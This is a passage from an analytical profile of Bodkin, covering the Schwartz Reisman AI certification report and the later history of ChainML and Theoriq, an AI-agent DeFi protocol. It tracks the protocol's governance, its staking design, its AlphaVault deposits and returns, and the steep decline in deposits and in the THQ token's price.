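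Vector still listed Bodkin among its leaders on 31 March 2022. On 15 December, the Vector Institute (2022) announced Ben Davies as its new chief information officer. Bodkin therefore probably left between those dates, in the year he founded ChainML.

### The certification project

Three months after Bodkin arrived, Schwartz Reisman began a project to create a worldwide certification mark for AI. Its partners were the World Economic Forum and AI Global, a non-profit that later became the Responsible AI Institute. In its launch announcement, Schwartz Reisman argued that existing promises of responsible AI were neither enforceable nor measurable, and gave Google's as an example. Bodkin had recommended Google's principles in Copenhagen a year earlier.

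The partners planned to agree on requirements, find a respected body to approve the scheme, design a method for independent auditors, and test it on real systems. They held an online launch event on 9 December 2020 and expected the project to take 12 to 18 months. The Responsible AI Institute's *Independent Certification Working Group Launched for Advancing Responsible AI* invited people to join IBM, OpenAI, PwC and others at the first meeting. Neither announcement mentions Bodkin. The Org, a site that collects professional profiles, lists him as an adviser to Schwartz Reisman on AI certification, but gives no dates.

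The main published result was the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report *Artificial Intelligence Certification*, released on 2 April 2024, almost 40 months after the launch event. It explains what a certification system would need but does not introduce a certification mark. Craig Shank chaired the working group, and Bodkin is listed among about twenty contributors, with ChainML as his affiliation. The contributors produced the report through group discussions, so there is no way to tell which ideas were his.

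Certification depends on several organisations checking one another. Suppose the bank wants to prove that its lending model is fair. A standards body first publishes a standard, which might set the tests to use and the largest acceptable gap between groups. The bank then hires a certification body, whose auditors examine the model and the bank's records. An accreditation body, such as the Standards Council of Canada, has already checked that those auditors are competent. If the model passes, the bank may display a mark that customers can rely on without understanding the tests.

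Much of this already existed for other products. Auditors had long certified computer security and safety-critical software, and the group thought that AI could build on their methods. The largest gap was at the start of the process, because nobody had settled what a certified AI system should achieve. AlgorithmWatch had counted over 170 frameworks for ethical AI, and a developer who followed one couldn't know whether a government would accept it. The group therefore recommended first that governments set the objectives, pay for the work and hire people who understand both AI and certification. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* explains that standards committees shouldn't choose society's goals. In the lending example, choosing between the two measures of fairness means deciding who gets loans.

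There was also too little demand. Auditors won't invest in a service nobody buys, and developers won't pay for a certificate no customer asks for. The group recommended that governments and other large buyers create demand by preferring certified systems, or by announcing that they would do so in a year or two. Governments could also require certification for high-risk uses. This would probably work, but several contributors had an interest in it, including people from Ernst & Young, Eticas and Armilla, which sell auditing or related services. The report also mentions Armilla's AI warranties as a promising development.

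The group's third recommendation was to finish the basic standards and make clear what each could certify. An auditor can certify either an organisation's procedures, known as its management system, or a particular product. The bank might have an excellent procedure for testing its models and still run an unfair model. Testing one model also gives little assurance about what will happen after the bank changes it. The group wanted joint certificates that cover both procedures and products. It also complained that companies were already treating general guidance as an auditing standard, which could let them pass with much less scrutiny.

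Finally, the group recommended research and better access to information, because AI is hard to certify even with good standards. A model may change every few weeks, so a certificate may soon be out of date. A model may also give different answers to the same question, which makes a simple pass or fail difficult. Until researchers find better tests, the group proposed examining how developers work, assessing likely harms and monitoring systems after certification. It also wanted the companies that sell such assessments to reveal more about their methods.

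Another difficulty is working out who is responsible for what. The bank may have bought its model from a supplier that adapted another company's model and runs it on a third company's computers. If an auditor asks what was in the training data, the bank may not know whom to ask. The group wanted a "reference architecture", a shared description of each party's responsibilities. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had published one for cloud computing in 2011, and large providers such as Amazon had used it to explain which security tasks were theirs and which were their customers'.

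The single worldwide AI certification mark that the partners planned in 2020 does not seem to exist in 2026, though other forms of certification do. Companies can have their AI management systems certified against an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which the group cited as a draft. The Responsible AI Institute awards its own badges to companies such as Blackbaud, which makes software for charities and schools. The institute has also opened a laboratory to test whether AI agents stay within set limits.

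## ChainML and Theoriq, 2022 to 2026

Bodkin founded ChainML in April 2022, probably around the time he left the Vector Institute. The company planned to combine machine learning with blockchains, shared records kept on many computers so that no single owner can alter them. His co-founders were Ethan Jackson, who led research, and David Mueller, who led product development. Theoriq also counts Arnaud Flament, the chief technology officer, as a co-founder. Much of the coverage of the company is promotional, including press releases and articles it paid for.

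ChainML first planned to let smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, use machine learning models. A contract that lends money, for example, would be safer if a model could estimate each borrower's risk. But every computer in the network has to repeat a smart contract's calculations, which makes a large model far too expensive to run there. If one outside computer runs the model instead, everyone has to trust its owner. ChainML wanted many independent operators to supply the computing power and the models, with a protocol (a set of shared rules) to make them agree on the result. It raised $4 million for this from IOSG Ventures and others in September 2022, according to The Block's *Decentralized machine learning protocol ChainML raises $4M led by IOSG Ventures* (2022).

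OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later. In DL Research's *Theoriq CEO on the agentic economy and the future of autonomous DeFi*, Bodkin said that his company recognised the demand for large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, only after that release. By late 2023 the company was working on specialised agents that would use these models and cooperate with one another. It built early versions for Space and Time, a blockchain data company.

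On 13 May 2024, ChainML announced that it had raised another $6.2 million at the end of 2023, in a round led by Hack VC. It also unveiled Theoriq, its protocol for agents. Bodkin told The Block that the company would have about 25 people by June (*Web3 AI platform ChainML raises $6.2 million in seed extension round*, 2024). He expected to open a test network that summer and the main network later in the year. The test network ran at the end of 2024, and the main network did not open until December 2025.

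By then the company was called Theoriq Labs. It had first designed the protocol for agents of every kind, but after talking to developers at a conference in Denver in 2025, it had decided to concentrate on agents for decentralised finance (DeFi), meaning lending, trading and investing run by programs on a blockchain instead of by banks or brokers. Pei Chen, the chief operating officer, who had worked at Goldman Sachs, describes the change in ChainCatcher's *Theoriq 2025 Annual Review* (2026).

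### Bodkin's reason for building it

Bodkin told DL Research that he wanted to help people build their own well-governed AI systems, "rather than having a handful of billionaires control the AI everyone depends on." He argued that AI is becoming very powerful, that a few companies and their owners will control it unless someone builds an alternative, and that shared protocols with good governance can spread that control among many people.

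Theoriq's litepaper, a technical outline published in summer 2024, claims that whoever controls the most powerful AI systems has immense power over society. AI's progress since 2022 makes it easy to accept that the technology is becoming very powerful, but its controllers' power over society also depends on how much people come to rely on those systems and on what governments allow.

It is also plausible that a few companies will control AI, since training the best models takes more money and computing power than most organisations have. But several competing companies have less power than a monopolist, because customers can switch between them. Developers can also download some capable models and run them on their own machines, though they usually depend on a well-funded company to release the next one.

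According to Theoriq's profile of Bodkin, his concern began at Google Cloud, where he saw a few people controlling AI's potential and "a narrow focus on commercialization of the technology". But in 2019 he presented Google's AI governance as a model for other companies. He may have changed his mind later, or kept his doubts to himself while he worked there.

He told the story differently to DL Research. He said he had seen what language models could do at Google, and he mentioned monopolists only after describing how keen Vector's corporate sponsors were on conversational AI. When ChainML announced its first funding in 2022, he spoke more mildly of an internet that "empowers users, creators and community". He may therefore have developed his warning about billionaires after he started the company.

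The third premise is the one Theoriq was supposed to prove, and it depends on how the protocol works.

### How the agents work together

A developer first registers an agent, and the protocol creates a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique blockchain entry that serves as the agent's permanent identity. Other agents and users can use it to check which agent they are dealing with.

Agents exchange messages by publishing and subscribing to channels. For example, an agent that follows interest rates at 50 lending services publishes each change once, and every agent subscribed to that channel receives it. The publishing agent doesn't need to identify the subscribers. Bodkin told DL Research that he had seen other developers' agents communicate through Twitter, which "proved to be a poor communication bus".

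The litepaper also proposes a way to choose which agents should work as a team. A user supplies a test, and a program searches for the team with the best score. With only 20 agents to choose from there are over a million possible teams, so it can't try them all. It instead estimates how much each untried team is likely to improve on the best score so far. It then multiplies that expected improvement, EI, by two other factors to decide which team to test next:

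```
priority = EI × (1 + log(1 + S)) × (1 + αD)
```

S is the amount of THQ, the network's token, that people have staked on the team, meaning locked up as a security deposit. D runs from 0 to 1 and measures how widely the stake is spread among different people, and α sets how much that spread matters.

The logarithm limits the influence of rich holders. With natural logarithms, the middle factor is 5.6 if S is 99 and 10.2 if S is 9,999, so a hundred times the stake less than doubles a team's priority. Priority affects only the order in which teams are tested, and the team with the best test score still wins. A rich holder could cheat a little by splitting tokens among many wallets to make the support look broad.

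Theoriq applied some of these ideas in AlphaVault, which it launched on 5 December 2025. Users deposit ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and a program called the Allocator Agent divides it among investment strategies. *Theoriq Launches AlphaVault with AI-Powered Active Management* (The Defiant, 2025) lists two initial strategies, a Lido vault that spread money over several DeFi services and a Chorus One product that earned rewards for helping to run Ethereum.

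DefiLlama, a site that tracks DeFi deposits, also lists "leveraged looping" among AlphaVault's later strategies. In a typical loop, an investor deposits ETH that is already earning rewards, borrows against it, uses the loan to get more of the same asset, and deposits that too. Repeating this multiplies the gain or loss, depending on whether the deposits earn more than the loans cost.

Smart contracts called "policy cages" limit which assets and services the agent may use and how large each position can be. If the limit for one service were 40 percent of the deposits, the contract would reject an instruction to put in 60 percent. Smart contracts can contain errors, so Theoriq's description of the cages as "unbreakable" in its press release is too strong. The cages also cannot prevent losses on investments that the rules permit.

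### What staking and slashing would cover

Theoriq's main answer to bad agents was slashing, taking away some or all of a stake as a penalty for misconduct. Agents would have to stake THQ to use the protocol, and other holders could delegate more to the agents they trusted. Those holders would share an agent's revenue but risk losing their tokens if the agent was slashed. Bodkin told DL Research that the stake effectively provided "an insurance layer".

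Theoriq planned to burn, or destroy, slashed tokens rather than pay them to the people who suffered the loss, as insurance would. *Theoriq Research Report*, an analysis by 0xjacobzhao, describes this plan, and Chen also described slashing as burning.

In a hypothetical case, an agent manages $1 million of deposits, and its operator and supporters have staked 2 million THQ, worth $200,000 at 10 cents each. The agent makes a reckless investment that its limits allow and loses $300,000. The system slashes the entire stake, but this destroys the tokens, so the depositors are still $300,000 poorer. If the system had given them the stake instead, selling it at 10 cents a token would have left them $100,000 short. If the price had fallen to one cent by then, the stake would have been worth only $20,000.

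Slashing could still discourage misconduct, especially if the operator owned most of the stake, since an operator who risked mainly other people's tokens would have less to lose. Someone would also have to decide whether an agent had cheated or merely had bad luck.

Theoriq had not settled such questions when it launched AlphaVault. Chen said in crypto.news' *How Theoriq turns AI agents into accountable yield machines* (2025) that delegation and slashing for agents were planned for 2026 and that the rules were "still being designed". She wanted only the stake delegated to the offending agent to be at risk, with a clear process for disputes. In *2026 Agentic Alpha* on 24 December, Bodkin (2025) put off delegation until the second half of 2026, along with a competition in which outside developers' agents would manage part of the vault. He wanted to prove first that Theoriq's own agents could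 earn good returns. It is not clear that either feature ever opened.

### Secret code and agent safety

Bodkin suggested that people staking tokens on an agent should judge it by its team, its past results and any code its developers had published. He admitted that the best agents would probably not be fully open source, because it is easy to trade against an agent when you know exactly how it works. For example, if an agent always sells once a price drops to $2,000, a rival can sell just before that and buy back more cheaply afterwards.

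His proposed remedy was a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. One agent would audit another inside it, and only a score would come out. This could work for some kinds of risk, but people would have to trust the auditing agent and the maker of the hardware. If the audited agent relied on a commercial model running elsewhere, the auditor could read the code that queried the model but couldn't inspect the model itself.

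In the DL Research interview, Bodkin discussed malicious agents and financial risk but not misaligned AI or government regulation. The litepaper, credited to Theoriq's whole team, has more on AI safety. It uses "misalignment" for a gap between an agent's intended behaviour and its output, and proposes AI evaluators to look for problems such as false statements, unfairness and phishing. It connects this to "superalignment", the problem of keeping AI aligned with human interests once it becomes more capable than the people supervising it.

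An evaluator may share an agent's blind spots, especially if both use the same underlying model. The litepaper therefore adds human evaluators, but acknowledges that one person can pose as many people to manipulate the results. It also provides for removing dangerous agents, without specifying what would justify removal, and suggests that the community might set up a safety council. A few months earlier, the AI certification report that Bodkin contributed to had instead called for governments to set the objectives.

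### Who would control the protocol

Bodkin wrote in his plan for 2026 that agents needed an economic framework without "centralized gatekeepers" who could revoke access at any time. But Theoriq's agents may use commercial models, whose suppliers are gatekeepers of this kind because they can raise prices, change the model or close an account. An agent that runs on a downloaded model avoids most of these problems, though the litepaper doesn't require this.

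Theoriq itself also relied on large companies. According to 0xjacobzhao, it received hundreds of thousands of dollars in cloud credits and access to powerful chips through start-up programmes run by Google and Nvidia. By 2026, Amazon's secure hardware held part of the key that authorised its vaults' transactions. Theoriq might spread the ownership of agents more widely, but it does not change who controls the best models.

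The community was supposed to control the protocol. In *HTX Ventures Invests in ChainML, Developer of Theoriq AI Agent Protocol*, a May 2024 press release published by ThePrint, Bodkin promised "a transparent, community-governed AI ecosystem". Under the litepaper, THQ holders could take part in decisions about upgrades. Such voting systems usually give more votes to people with more tokens. Holders who locked up their tokens for longer, up to two years, would also get more power.

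Theoriq set aside 30 percent of THQ for investors, 24 percent for core contributors, 28 percent for its treasury and 18 percent for community incentives. If votes are proportional to tokens, investors and core contributors together have 54 percent, enough to outvote the treasury and the community combined.

In May 2026, CoinGecko's *Theoriq THQ Price* listed wallets with even more concentrated holdings. The foundation held about half of all THQ, the team and its advisers 27 percent, and investors 6 percent, which left about a sixth for everyone else. These holdings don't measure voting power, because the foundation may have been keeping tokens to distribute later, and locked tokens may not count.

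Theoriq still distributes votes more broadly than an ordinary start-up, which gives the public none. But this is a strange defence against billionaires, because they can buy tokens too. At the price on 28 November 2026, half of all THQ was worth about $3.7 million, a small sum for a billionaire, although buying that much would drive up the price and there might not be enough sellers.

### Deposits, returns and the price of THQ

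AlphaVault attracted $23 million within five days, according to Chen, who dates the launch to November rather than 5 December. On 24 December, Bodkin put the total at over $21 million and the annual return at above 10 percent. Theoriq was offering early depositors a share of 10 million THQ, worth $1.7 million at the token's highest price, which is probably why many of them deposited money.

Depositors soon withdrew most of the money. DefiLlama's figures begin on 27 February 2026, and by the end of that month AlphaVault had only $3.1 million. Deposits briefly reached $5.1 million in March, then fell to about $182,000 by the end of June and about $65,000 by 28 November. The price of ETH affects these dollar amounts, but it can't alone explain a fall of more than 99 percent from Bodkin's figure.

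AlphaVault also had few users. Theoriq had reported 2.1 million wallets on its test network, but Staking Rewards' *Mellow Theoriq AlphaVault ETH* counted only 201 in AlphaVault around June 2026. People on a test network don't have to risk their own money, and Theoriq rewarded its testers, which gave people a reason to open many wallets each.

A second vault took deposits of gold-backed tokens and borrowed against them to invest. It had nine user wallets and $104,000 around May, according to Staking Rewards' *Upshift finance Theoriq Gold*. By 30 November the two vaults together had about $168,000, according to DefiLlama.

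The returns were modest. Fordefi (2026), which supplies Theoriq's wallet software, published Theoriq's own figures for the second quarter of 2026. After fees, AlphaVault earned 1.20 percent in three months, or 4.85 percent a year, and the gold vault earned 3.92 percent a year. Neither vault lost money in any month of the quarter. Bodkin had hoped to add at least three percentage points to a return of over 10 percent, though his December figure probably included temporary rewards.

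Chen had told crypto.news that the company would compare its returns with benchmark strategies, but the published figures include no such comparison, so they don't show whether the agents did better than a simpler investment. At those rates, depositors would earn about $7,000 a year on $168,000, so Theoriq's fees on it must be tiny.

THQ reached about $0.17 on 16 December 2025. By July 2026 it had fallen to $0.012, according to DefiLlama's *Theoriq (THQ)*, and on 28 November it was at $0.0073, almost 96 percent below its peak. Chen blamed the launch price on a weak market and competition from Christmas. The token's later fall also coincided with the loss of deposits, which were supposed to generate fees for people who staked THQ.

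Members of the public who had bought THQ before the launch did badly. BeInCrypto's *Theoriq Launches Community Sale via Kaito Capital Launchpad, Releases THQ Tokenomics* (2025) gives a valuation of $75 million for the July 2025 sale, or 7.5 cents a token if that valuation covered all one billion tokens. Buyers could sell only a quarter of their tokens at launch and had to wait at least a year for the rest. Someone who sold that quarter at the peak price would have recovered about 57 percent of what they had paid for all their tokens.

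By July 2026, Theoriq had also moved away from autonomous agents. Its staff set and approved every strategy and position, while software monitored the investments, checked transactions and reduced risk within fixed limits. At least two-thirds of a group of secure machines had to approve each transaction. Other software simulated it and checked its effect on the vault's debts and total value. Fordefi's system then applied its own rules and signed the transaction using multi-party computation, so that the complete key never existed in one place. This was one of the techniques Bodkin's team had taught at Vector. The arrangement is probably safer than letting an agent manage the money by itself, but it leaves the agent much less to decide.

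Fordefi names Chen as Theoriq's chief executive. Bodkin still had that title on 24 December 2025, when he published his plan for 2026. It is unclear when or why he gave it up, or whether he still works for the company.
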